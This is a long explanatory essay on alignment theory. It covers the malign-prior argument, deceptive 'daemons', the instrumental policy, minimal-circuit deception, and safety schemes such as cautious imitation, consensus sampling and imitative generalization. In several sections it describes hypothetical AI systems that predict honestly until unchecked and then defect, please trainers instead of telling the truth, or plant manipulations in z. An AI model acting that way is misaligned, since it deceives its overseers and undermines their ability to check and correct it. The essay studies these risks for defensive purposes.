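Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, without looking inside the networks, by assuming that training trades off a predictor's fit to the data against its complexity. The clumsy-language example involves the same kind of tradeoff. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trains networks on the output of universal Turing machines, and the results suggest that the networks can learn general-purpose prediction strategies. But the two urn predictors are short formulas, and we don't need to posit an agent to explain what the networks learned in either experiment.

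Christiano himself had given a reason to doubt this step. In a 2018 post, *Open question*, he considered "daemons", his name at the time for agents that predict well only because it serves their goals. Suppose a circuit contains a daemon that works out whether it should predict well and concludes that it should. A smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and have the conclusion built in, so it could never reach a different one. He therefore suspected that the most computationally efficient way to solve a problem doesn't involve daemons.

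The same trick may not work on short programs. In the 2016 argument, the program specifies the laws of a universe, and the agents evolve inside it. No line of code contains their motives, so nobody can shorten the program by deleting those motives. A program that stated the agents' prediction methods directly, without simulating the agents, might be much longer. Christiano was "pretty convinced" that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, and he attributed the problem to its unlimited computation.

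Real networks fall in between, because their computation is limited but they also reuse the same weights in many places, which favours short descriptions. Christiano suspected that daemons are a problem for some realistic learning procedures too, though in a different form. Even the case of the smallest circuit is hard to settle, because a daemon's code might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into a smaller one without the daemon. This rules out most of the obvious ways to prove that a smaller circuit exists. One reviewer of the post credits it with prompting later work that offered a promising framework for showing that even minimal circuits can contain daemons.

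So the step from a better prior to an agent requires the further premise that the simplest way to specify good reasoning is to specify a reasoner with aims. This premise is fairly plausible when the prior does not penalize computation, but whether it holds for neural networks is an open question.

### How much a network resembles the universal prior

Christiano's argument is about universal priors in theory, but he thinks its points apply equally well to deep networks in practice. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* also extends the anthropic problem to sufficiently large convolutional networks, a type often used for images.

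Newer mathematics gives this some support. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studies networks that repeatedly apply the same layer, with unlimited memory and weights stored to a fixed precision. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for some function. Musat proves that for large K, the smallest total size of the weights that compute the function approaches K/log₂K, counting the smallest nonzero weight as one unit. A function with a million-bit program would need weights totalling about 50,000 units. Developers routinely use weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. If training found the best possible solution, weight decay could favour short programs about as strongly as the universal prior does.

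Training doesn't generally find the best possible solution, and Musat's preliminary work suggests that the usual probability distributions over weights do not reproduce the universal prior. The theorem is also too imprecise to determine whether a prior is malign. Musat's approximation can be off by thousands of bits for a million-bit function, while the agents in the invented camera example had an advantage of only 40 bits.

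Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg is more cautious about the comparison. Any predictor that someone can run corresponds to a computable measure of description length, but the universal prior uses an uncomputable one. A network may well be biased toward simple functions, but only by its own measure of simplicity, and a malign hypothesis would have to be simple by that measure.

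### Two ways a bad prior could matter

Christiano's first worry is that a bad prior puts aligned agents at a disadvantage. The simplest predictor may do well on questions developers can check but poorly on some others that people care about. An unaligned AI with a simple goal might never need to answer those other questions, so the same prior would hurt the aligned AI more, even if developers built both the same way.

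He also worries about treachery. The simplest program that predicts well might be pursuing something unrelated to prediction, because many different goals give an agent a reason to predict well for a while, and some goals are easier to specify than others. Such a program would have no reason to keep predicting well once nobody could check its answers, and it might then do something catastrophic. The 2016 argument reaches the same conclusion, but here the agent only has to be a simple program that training can find. It doesn't have to live in another universe or know anything about universal priors.

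*Notes on Learning the Prior* treats the first worry mainly as the problem of specifying what developers want, and the second as the familiar danger of a deceptive agent arising inside a network. The two worries depend on different premises. If good priors needn't be agents, the case for expecting deception is much weaker, but a network with no aims can still be useless on questions that its developers can't check.

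### Inaccessible information

Christiano had described the problem of unchecked questions earlier, in *Inaccessible information* (2020). He calls information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gives checkable answers would also get it right. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible, but what she is thinking probably isn't, even if a model relies on a detailed picture of her thoughts to predict her words.

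*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by imagining a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead. They can check its predictions against the sky, but they don't learn from this why the planets move as they do.

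Developers could also train the model to describe Alice's thoughts, and penalise answers that are implausible or contradict each other. An honest model would need extra machinery to put its picture of Alice into words. A different model could give whatever answer would most please its trainer, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. This may take less machinery, because the model can already predict what people will say and do, including how its trainers will react. Consistency checks don't help much, since a model that understands the checks can pass them.

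The instrumental policy seems to waste computation, because the model computes the truth and then computes what to say. As with daemons in circuits, a preference for models that use less computation might therefore favour honesty. But a commenter pointed out that an honest model also has to select which true statements are relevant and how to phrase them, so it may not use much less computation. Christiano's own reservation was that a preference for simple models seems important for good predictions, and replacing it with a preference for less computation would make the models less competitive.

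He thought inaccessible information would become dangerous if people care about it, it gives a competitive advantage, and some AI systems can use it to pursue their own goals. To illustrate the advantage, he imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on easily measured figures. Its code would become unmaintainable, and it would use up its customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators. Businesses run by people who rely on checkable figures might lose in the same way to AI systems that can also use inaccessible information. The odds are also uneven, because an AI can help people flourish only if one particular quantity is accessible, but it can become dangerous if any long-term goal that benefits from gaining influence is accessible.

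In the failure story for amplification and debate, the methods miss knowledge that resembles intuition. An experienced programmer may feel that some code will be hard to maintain, with no better justification than a long record of being right. A network can acquire similar knowledge by fitting millions of examples. Amplification may not capture it, because there may be no set of easier questions whose answers add up to the intuition. In debate, a system that has the intuition may have no argument to give the judge. Systems trained with these methods then lack the knowledge, which gives an advantage to an unaligned system trained directly on the examples.

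In this story, amplification and debate fail Christiano's standard because the systems they train aren't competitive, not because those systems are deceptive. He didn't think it very plausible that either method alone could solve alignment at scale, but he still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy available. He told a reader that he hadn't become more pessimistic and was trying to pin down the hard cases. He called the argument informal and saw a reasonable chance that one of its gaps would allow a solution.

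### A prior that no inner agent can beat

The 2016 argument and *Inaccessible information* both led Christiano to favor giving the system a better prior from the start. He had looked at many ways to contain the consequences of a bad prior, but he now preferred to remove the inner agent's advantage. In the character-counting example, this means starting with the ordinary language. The direct explanation then takes 200 characters and the route through an interpreter takes 260. At one bit per character, the indirect route has about 2^60 times less weight instead of 2^1,200 times more.

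Christiano asks for a prior that is competitive by the standard of people's real beliefs, meaning the ones they would endorse. No network can match that standard exactly, because its computation is limited. But if a network learns an inner prior that predictably does better than the one it started with, limited computation can't fully explain the original prior's shortfall, because the same network is capable of better.

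He thinks competitiveness makes a system more stable. A system that uses an inferior method tends to shift towards a more efficient one, and developers who try to prevent this will "always be fighting an uphill struggle". Suppose they found and deleted one interpreter from the clumsy language. Any other interpreter of the same length would still save 1,200 characters. The ordinary language offers no such saving, so they would have nothing to keep suppressing.

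Ebtekar and colleagues prove something close to this for an idealised learner. They propose a universal prior that measures program length relative to all the information its user already has, so an interpreter already on the user's machine adds almost nothing to a program's length. Another predictor can beat this prior only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. Their paper is about why learning works, and its connection to Christiano's remedy is an inference. Like the original limit on total loss, the result is weak as a safety guarantee because it allows one badly timed lie.

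Someone also has to decide which beliefs the right prior would lead to. Christiano wrote that people believe the universe is lawful and simple, and that it seems absurd to infer that the world is the dream of a rational agent. Readers objected that people might well be living in a simulation. He replied that on a simple count the vast majority of people like us probably are, though this is less clear on a more realistic measure. He had meant only that this particular argument for it was absurd, and he called the whole subject "kind of a complicated mess". If people can't agree on how likely they are to be in a simulation, it will be hard to tell whether a prior that gives the idea serious weight is wrong.

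Christiano nevertheless called finding the right prior "plan A" and thought it looked feasible enough to pursue. His candidate, "learning the prior", would take the prior from human judgement. He wrote that it was "unclear how serious these problems are in practice" for neural networks, although he considered them huge obstacles in theory and saw a reasonable chance that they would cause real trouble. He thought the work worthwhile even if the problems were not critical, because he wanted a solution that didn't depend on unknown facts about future AI systems.

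## Schemes that accept malign hypotheses and try to outvote them

Repairing the prior is difficult partly because each repair can give the agents a new opening. Jessica Taylor worked through several repairs in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. In Taylor's example, a person will think in a sealed room for a year and then produce some bits. Developers ask a predictor for those bits now, which would give them the results of a year's thought without the wait.

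Even if the developers build in the anthropic update, so that the agents no longer gain from it, alien civilisations could build many copies of the predictor, guess what data the developers will feed it, and give their copies the same data followed by a manipulative message. If most predictors that see this data belong to aliens, a predictor that reasons correctly about where it might be should expect the message. Excluding simulated Earths may not help, because aliens with spare galaxies could use real planets, which Taylor calls zoos, and influence the person in the room with nanobots.

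The developers might then give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, since a natural Earth should have more influence than a zoo. But the developers would need to know in advance which regions are important, and aliens could give their zoos control of a region the developers had overrated. Taylor was pessimistic about solving this problem before having a working predictor, and reported that Christiano was too.

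One commenter divided the problem into finding a prior that gives the correct hypothesis roughly as much weight as the malicious ones, and finding a safe way to act while both still have substantial weight. Christiano's "plan A" targets the first part. Acting cautiously could work even if the prior is still partly malign, because malicious hypotheses lose weight each time someone checks a point on which they disagree with the truth, so they can't disagree with it all the time.

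### Acting only where the leading models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turned this kind of caution into an algorithm. Their imitator learns to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would act, in a world that never resets after a mistake. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight, which is the prior weight updated on every action the demonstrator has chosen so far.
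2. It keeps the leading models. The nth model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the top n models, where α is a small number set by the developers.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives to the demonstrator choosing it.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and with the probability left over it asks the demonstrator to choose.

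In symbols, where π(a) is the probability that model π gives to action a:

probability of taking a without asking = the minimum of π(a) over the leading models π

θ = 1 − the sum of these minimums over all actions

Here θ is the probability of asking. Suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The second model stays because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99. The third drops out because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1.

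Suppose one of the two remaining models gives two possible actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest probabilities are 0.2 for the first action and 0.1 for the second. They add up to 0.3, so the imitator asks with probability 0.7.

If the first model is the true one, the second action has a total probability of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.17, compared with 0.1 if the demonstrator acted alone. As long as the true model is among the leaders, no action is more than twice as likely at a given step as it would be under the demonstrator, so an action the demonstrator would never take doesn't happen.

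This is stricter than a majority vote, since a single honest model among the leading models can block an action that all the others support. When an honest model is among them, a confident false prediction at the decisive moment leads only to a query to the demonstrator, whose answer counts against the models that made the prediction.

### How many questions it takes

Let w be the prior weight of the true model and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

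the expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

If every model is certain of what the demonstrator will do, θ is always 0 or 1, and this limits the expected number of questions. Otherwise the imitator might never stop asking, but it must ask less and less often.

They also prove that the true model stays among the leaders at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. To keep the risk of losing it to at most 1 in 1,000, developers would set α to w/1,000. The limit on questions then grows with the fourth power of 1/w.

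In practice the imitator may need far fewer questions than the theorem's limit. In a toy example, it chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who quit if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. There are about half a million models, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator averaged about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. But each model here is a list of twelve fixed probabilities, so none of them could give good predictions for a while and then misleading ones.

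Another theorem directly limits how likely a disaster is with the imitator in charge, if that disaster would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. But the limit falls very slowly as the event gets rarer under the demonstrator. With the toy example's numbers, it drops below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible in a world without resets, but this one is far too weak to certify a real system.

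All these results assume that one of the models matches the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many contexts. Developers also have to estimate w to choose α, and the paper has no general method for doing so.

The malign-prior argument makes that estimate critical. Suppose malign models together outweigh the true one by k bits, or a factor of 2^k. The true model stays among the leaders only if α is below about 2^(−k). If α is higher, the true model can drop out, and the imitator then takes a disastrous action without asking whenever the malign models agree on it. If α is low enough, the true model can still block such an action by disagreeing, but every malign model of similar weight can also force questions.

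### The debate over the query bound

Cohen presented the result to alignment researchers as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the discussion, Christiano described a hard case with N decisions and N equally weighted hypotheses about a perfectly predictable person, only one of them true. On all but one of the decisions, a single false hypothesis, different each time, predicts the wrong action while the others predict the right one. On the remaining decision, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the true one predicts otherwise. Because one hypothesis disagrees with the rest every time, and nobody can identify the dangerous decision in advance, the imitator has to ask about every decision.

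The number of questions therefore grows at least as fast as 1/w. Christiano thought w might be below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a model of a human, which would make the scheme hopeless. Cohen agreed that the number could be no better than 1/w and said the paper's bound was worse.

But Cohen found the hard case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. If the first thing the imitator observes is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that initially outweigh the true one will probably have predicted a different paragraph. As long as each observation keeps eliminating half of the remaining rivals, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Eventually the surviving rivals may all be treacherous models, which could predict correctly but deliberately err at different times. By then the true model's share is roughly its prior weight divided by that of the treacherous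 models, and this ratio could be far more than 2^(−10¹⁴). Cohen also expected many treacherous models to err at the same times, so that one answer would eliminate many of them.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy then sketched a simpler algorithm whose count depends on this same ratio. There are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis is deterministic. Kosoy's safety assumptions were:

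- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, a known number, so developers can discard every hypothesis below δ.
- Malign hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most ε, also known.
- A predictor that uses any part of the prior without malign hypotheses is safe.
- Asking the user instead of predicting never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

On each round, the algorithm adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and does the same for 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if the other is zero, it outputs the action with the larger total. Otherwise it makes a query. Removing every malign hypothesis would not reverse a lead of more than ε, so a predictor without them would have given the same output.

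While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the algorithm asks only when the two sides are nearly equal in weight. Each answer therefore removes about half the weight, and it takes roughly log₂(1/ε) questions to reduce the total to around ε. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, which adds at most about ε/δ questions. If ε is 2^(−20) and δ is 2^(−30), the limit is about 20 + 1,024 questions. If δ is 2^(−60) instead, the limit is over a trillion, and answering that many at one per second would take about 35,000 years.

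Christiano agreed that this settled the count for deterministic people. For people who behave partly at random, he expected the ratio to be squared, since treachery could then consist of small shifts in probability. Cohen was slightly less sure that the extension would be easy, because probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity. The table compares how the three counts grow, without constant factors or the logarithmic term.

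| Malign lead over the true hypothesis | Kosoy's sketch, deterministic person | Christiano's expectation, partly random person | Cohen and colleagues' proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 40 bits | 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 10⁴⁸ |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ | 10¹²⁰ |

So the scheme could be practical if the malign lead is a few bits, but not if it is close to the 40 bits in the invented camera example. Christiano assigned significant probability to a lead of 100 bits or more. Kosoy conceded that a malign hypothesis could save many bits by having a simpler readout rule, and proposed a prior meant to remove this advantage. It would draw the laws of physics from the universal prior, then pass the output through a randomly wired machine, usually with many states. Every hypothesis would then have ample room for a complex readout rule, so the agents would gain little from having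 a simple one.

Christiano worried that a universe could run every possible program and rely on this free allowance to pick out the right one. Kosoy answered that the allowance isn't free for that purpose, because picking out a program of n bits requires about n of the machine's random connections to come out exactly right. In a machine with m states, the chance of that is roughly m^(−n), far below the 2^(−n) probability of writing the program directly.

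They still disagreed about what would happen if the new prior had other flaws. Christiano feared that an attacker would find any such flaw. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless, because agents that evolved in universes favoured by a bias in the prior would tend to share that bias and to target other universes like their own. Christiano preferred his own remedy, a prior that no inner agent can beat. Kosoy didn't understand the proposal and asked for a link.

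Even if malign hypotheses had only a small lead, these schemes would face practical problems. Christiano pointed out that efficient learning algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, as a trained network does, so keeping all the serious rivals running could multiply the computation needed by ε/δ. That would violate his requirement that aligned systems be competitive. He also worried that many aligned systems might stop to ask for help at the same moment. In reply, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project, whose task would be to work out how to organise the world.

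### Newer ways of combining predictions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar caution to predicting harm. It considers a set of theories, one of which is correct. Averaging their predictions could miss a real danger if the other theories outweigh the correct one. A more cautious approach is to use the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. For IID data, the paper proves that this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true theory's.

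The word "eventually" matters if the prior is malign. Suppose the true theory trails a malign one by 40 bits and assigns probability 1 to an action causing harm, while the malign theory assigns one in a million. The malign theory's product of weight and harm probability is about a million times larger, so the guardrail reports a risk of one in a million. The proof relies on data that distinguish the two theories, but a malign theory would make the same predictions as the true one until it was too late.

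*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines the outputs of several trained models, using a method adapted from copyright protection. Developers choose s, the number of models they assume are safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. On each attempt, the algorithm draws an output from a random model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it abstains. For the two models in the earlier example, with s and R both set to 1, it takes the two actions with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and abstains with probability 0.7, the same probability with which the imitator would ask.

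The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, even if the others are adversarial. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) sets a similar goal for a group in which fewer than half the models behave arbitrarily.

Because consensus sampling counts models and ignores their prior weight, simplicity gives a malign model no advantage. But the developers have to supply the safe models. If the same malign prior shaped every model they trained, none might be safe, and training the models independently would not help.

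Safe models must also give similar probabilities to the same outputs, or the algorithm will nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. It never returned a picture with a hidden number, and it abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. But the other two sources were the same image model, so they were guaranteed to agree. Independently trained language models may agree very little on long answers.

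Other assumptions can limit the number of questions too. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. They prove that the number of questions it asks and its total shortfall in reward both grow more slowly than the time it runs, even when some mistakes are permanent. With a malign hypothesis, it would be hard to decide which situations count as similar, because a situation where the hypothesis would give a false prediction might look just like many harmless ones.

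Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is unlikely to find a dangerous predictor in the first place. They group possible predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a fraction. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

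These schemes explicitly include predictors that explain the data through "a hidden strategic actor". But the malign-prior argument gives a reason to doubt that coordinated errors are rare, because one short program containing an agent can produce any number of them. Training also aims at the predictions that follow from a chosen prior and the data, so if malign hypotheses dominate that prior, a perfectly trained predictor will reproduce their deceptive predictions. The proof assumes a neutral prior and excludes priors engineered to cause harm, but a prior that is malign by accident would violate the same assumption.

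### Penalties on computation

Another way to weaken malign hypotheses is to use a speed prior, which penalises running time as well as length and so would count heavily against programs that simulate whole universes. Taylor doubted that this would be enough, because a hypothesis could reason abstractly about the chance that Earth is in a zoo, without simulating the aliens, and such reasoning might be short and fast. A commenter asked how the program could then predict what message the aliens would send.

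Taylor also reports Christiano's suggestion that neural networks are probably benign if they never reuse a weight. Each step of computation in such a network needs its own correctly set weights, which heavily penalizes extra computation. This is close to the smallest-circuit question that Christiano posed in *Open question*, where a daemon's reasoning about whether to cooperate seems unnecessary, so a smaller circuit could omit it.

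Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that even the smallest circuit can be deceptive if the task requires it to learn. His argument runs as follows:

1. Consider a large collection of tasks such as "classify this image, given these training examples". The smallest circuit that handles them all may contain a learning algorithm, which finds a model for each task and runs it.
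2. The smallest learning algorithm need not look for the smallest models. It might look for simple ones, and on some task the simplest successful model might be deceptive.
3. Combine the whole collection into a single task that begins by drawing one of the originals at random. The same circuit is still the smallest that does well enough on average, and on some draws it now runs a deceptive model.

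The penalty removes waste from the outer circuit but doesn't apply to the models that the circuit finds. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

The formal proof covers only the third step. It shows that a collection of tasks with this problem exists if and only if a single such task does. As one commenter observed, the proof never uses any property of deception, or even the assumption that the circuit learns. The rest of the argument depends on whether the first two steps are true.

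Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would use learning. People use machine learning because they can't write the solution directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that people could find, so it could have good policies built in. Hubinger replied that stored answers take up more room with every new task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so learning must take less room once there are enough tasks. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to imagine a table of answers being smaller than a step-by-step search. The commenter accepted that a plain table would be larger but still expected direct rules of thumb to be smaller than a general search. Neither could produce the smallest circuit for a realistic task.

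Ordinary training doesn't apply this speed penalty. A standard network does the same amount of computation for each input, whatever it uses the computation for, and weight decay penalises large weights rather than long running times. Deceptive reasoning would still take capacity away from the task, but that may barely affect performance in a network with capacity to spare. Developers who wanted a speed penalty would have to change the training method and find a version of the penalty that also applies to whatever the network learns to search for.

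## Imitative generalization: replacing the network's prior with a human one

A penalty on computation changes which hypotheses a network favours, but people might still find those hypotheses absurd. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed getting a better prior from people's judgements and leaving the searching and imitating to networks. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained it more simply and renamed it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). Barnes called it more of a research proposal than an algorithm, because so many questions were still open.

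### From hired forecasters to a search for background knowledge

Suppose a company has a few years of forecasting questions with known answers and wants answers to new questions about the coming years. The usual approach is to train a network on the old questions and run it on the new ones. How the network extrapolates depends on details of training, such as a preference for small weights, that have little to do with what a person would believe after studying the old questions.

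If both sets are small, the company can hire a forecaster to study the old questions and answer the new ones. If only the new set is large, the forecaster can answer a random sample of it, and a network can learn to predict the forecaster's answers to the rest. The sample and the remainder come from the same distribution, so the network only has to generalize to IID cases, while the forecaster generalizes from the old questions to the new ones.

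But nobody can study billions of old questions. Christiano therefore proposed searching for a text, z, that would serve a person almost as well as having studied them. It might contain a few methods for extrapolating trends, some background assumptions and estimates of many quantities. The scheme works like this:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for z are, and a model learns to imitate these judgements. Its output is Prior(z).
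2. People look at one old case x at a time and say how likely each answer y would be if z were true. A second model learns to imitate them, and its output is f(y|x, z).
3. A search looks for the best z, using the formula below. As it reaches new candidates, people judge some of those too, and both models keep learning.
4. People use the winning text, z*, to answer a random sample of the new cases.
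5. A final model learns to imitate those answers and then handles the remaining new cases.

The formula for step 3 is:

z* = the z that maximises log Prior(z) + the sum of log f(y|x, z) over all old cases (x, y)

This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, with a sum in place of the product. So z* is the text a person would find most probable after updating on all the old cases, though no one looks at more than one case at a time.

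People can compare two texts and say which is more believable, so they don't have to put a number on the plausibility of either. A text can also express uncertainty, for example with the claim that each infected person infects between two and three others, with every value in that range equally likely. Prior(z) then measures how far the text z departs from what people believed beforehand.

One reader worried that facts about the data would end up hidden in f, where nobody could read them. Christiano replied that f only has to match what a person would say given z and isn't scored on being right about the world, so a fact improves the score only if it is in z. He compared the person to the programming language of a universal prior and z to the program. He wanted to replace the clumsy programming language with a person because a search among explanations in human terms starts close to what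 people believe.

### The husky example

Barnes illustrates the scheme with people who know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. They have labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow, and they want to label new photos in which some huskies are on grass. A network might learn that a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky, or that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Both rules fit the labelled photos, but only the second works for huskies on grass.

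The table gives invented scores for 100 photos, each labelled husky or not husky. The scores are base-2 logarithms, so a difference of one is a factor of two.

| Instructions z | log Prior(z) | Fit to 100 photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| "A husky is a small dog with short hair" | −20 | −332 | −352 |
| "It's a husky if the lower half of the photo is mostly white" | −50 | −15 | −65 |
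| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | −20 | −15 | −35 |

Without instructions, people give each correct label a probability of 50% and lose one bit per photo. With either of the last two instructions, they give it 90% and lose about 0.15 bits per photo. Both rules fit the data equally well, but people find the white-pixel rule much less plausible as an account of what a husky is, so the wolf rule scores 30 bits better, which is odds of about a billion to one.

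Suppose the network's own prior gives the white-pixel rule −10 bits and the wolf rule −30, since counting white pixels is simple. The totals become −25 and −45, so the wrong rule scores 20 bits higher. Each labelled photo of a husky on grass would lower the white-pixel rule's score by about 3 bits relative to the wolf rule's, because people following the white-pixel rule would give the correct label a probability of 10% instead of 90%. Seven such photos would be enough to correct the network. The human prior gives the right result without them, which is useful when the missing cases lie in the future or are too dangerous to collect.

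Once the search has found the wolf rule, people use it to label a sample of the new photos, including some taken on grass, and the final model learns from their labels. Barnes notes that the example is artificial, since anyone who wanted to label dogs could buy a breed guide. The scheme is meant for tasks that have no such guide and where the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

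A reader asked whether developers could simply train a model to predict the future and explain itself, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious. According to a reply under Barnes's post, nothing would force such an explanation to match the model's real reasoning. Under imitative generalization, people must use z to make their predictions, so a z that only sounds good scores poorly.

### What the scheme leaves unsolved

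The final model is still a network with its own prior, and one reader of *Learning the prior* asked whether the method had only relocated the problem. Christiano answered that people can label as many random samples of the new cases as the developers want, and that networks do fine on IID data.

Kokotajlo questioned this. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 human answers and then gives 10,000 answers in use. It can't tell training from use, but it could give a catastrophic answer at random, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Evan Hubinger agreed that with limited data, training can still produce a deceptive model that defects some of the time.

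Christiano agreed that IID training limits only average error, and that developers would need something else, such as a form of adversarial training that searches for inputs where the model misbehaves, to deal with failures too rare to appear in training. But he argued that without something like z, developers "weren't even in the game", because they couldn't tell good behaviour from bad and so had nothing to train towards. He also agreed that an image classifier built this way would still be vulnerable to images altered to fool it, and that in reality a model's inputs will drift away from its training data.

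*Notes on Learning the Prior* is more sceptical that the scheme would prevent deception. Data never really come from one fixed source, and a model might track the date or notice when its developers can no longer modify it, so it would not need to defect at random. The scheme therefore does much more to address Christiano's worry that a bad prior makes networks useless on questions nobody can check than his other worry, that it makes them turn on their developers.

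Imitative generalization might also make amplification and debate more competitive, because the search through a huge dataset happens only once, to find z. Without z, an assistant that needs a lesson from the dataset has to work through it again for each question. According to a reply under Barnes's post, developers then have to accept the delay, distrust the answers or hope that they are right.

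### Could a malign learner corrupt z?

A reader of *Learning the prior* who knew the malign-prior argument asked how anyone could start with a learner whose prior might be malign and end up with one known to be safe. An agent that could manipulate the learner's predictions would have the same reason to manipulate z, and would try to make z look harmless to anyone inspecting it. The reader could think of only two defences: a learner too stupid to plant anything in z, or tools good enough to expose whatever it planted.

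The search for z is more exposed to treacherous models than the networks that imitate people's judgements. Those networks train on IID samples, so their errors are small on average, although Kokotajlo's problem of rare treacherous outputs remains. In the search, many candidates for z may fit the old data equally well but disagree about the future. A treacherous model that guided the search could propose whichever one served its goals, and only people's sense of what is plausible would count against that candidate.

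A suggestion Christiano made in reply to a different question would help if z contains a passage that affects only new cases. A model assessing the plausibility of z would have a reason to point to that passage, since it makes z more complicated without improving the fit to the old cases.

But in the original argument the lie doesn't have to be written out, because the agents decide when to tell it. The equivalent here would be a z containing an instruction to trust the output of some opaque calculation. People would probably find that implausible in a text of a few pages. If z were far too long to read, or contained parts that people had to take on trust, they might not notice the instruction. This extension of the malign-prior argument to z is an inference and does not come from Christiano or Barnes. It implies that the scheme's safety depends heavily on the form z takes.

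### Text, a library or a network with labels

If z is a few pages of text, people can read all of it, but the forecasts would be only as good as a well-briefed person's. Someone who had practised on the data for years would do better, and so would an ordinary network. Barnes adds that text is hard to search over. Developers training a network can calculate which small change to each weight would improve the score, but they can't do this for words. Christiano suggested having people propose and revise candidates, training a model to imitate their proposals, and searching among that model's internal codes.

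To get beyond human level, Christiano imagined z as a library of books about the world. Two AI systems could assume that everything in the library is true and debate what to predict for a case, while the judge reads only the passages they cite. The library might contain trillions of words, so another model would represent it by taking a number i and producing the ith word. He doubted that a plain sequence of words would work and preferred a tree in which each complicated idea leads to slightly simpler ones, until they are simple enough for a person to read. The model would then have to simplify ideas only one step at a time.

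Barnes doubts that words can efficiently convey everything a network learns. A blind person who had to label photos using only written instructions would need to be told how to detect edges pixel by pixel. The task would be much easier with a network that already detects floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, and notes on which part detects what. So z could be a network plus notes, such as that neuron 327 indicates dog ears.

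The notes might be wrong. A note that calls the snow detector a husky detector would fit the training photos perfectly. The hope is that people would see that this "husky detector" does not depend on ears, tail or coat, and would judge the annotated network implausible. Barnes compares this to Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and let people use that knowledge without running the network. Both ideas require a version of the network's knowledge that people can understand, and nobody knows whether one always exists.

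About a year after publishing the scheme, Christiano explained in the comments that he had mostly given up on a z much larger than the network. The weights are already a compressed record of the data, and an aligned system only has to compete with them, so z doesn't need to be bigger than the weights. But it can't be much smaller if it has to contain everything useful that the network has learned. He expected the two to be roughly the same size and z to look a lot like a network's weights. He thought this would be really hard to achieve, and wondered whether it was "just a reframing of the original problem". He assumed that people have plenty of time to study z, and left the case where they don't for later.

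His estimate makes the original proposal less appealing, since the human prior was trustworthy there partly because people could read what they were judging. If z resembles a network, the scheme needs much of the interpretability that it seemed not to require.

### How plausible is a whole library?

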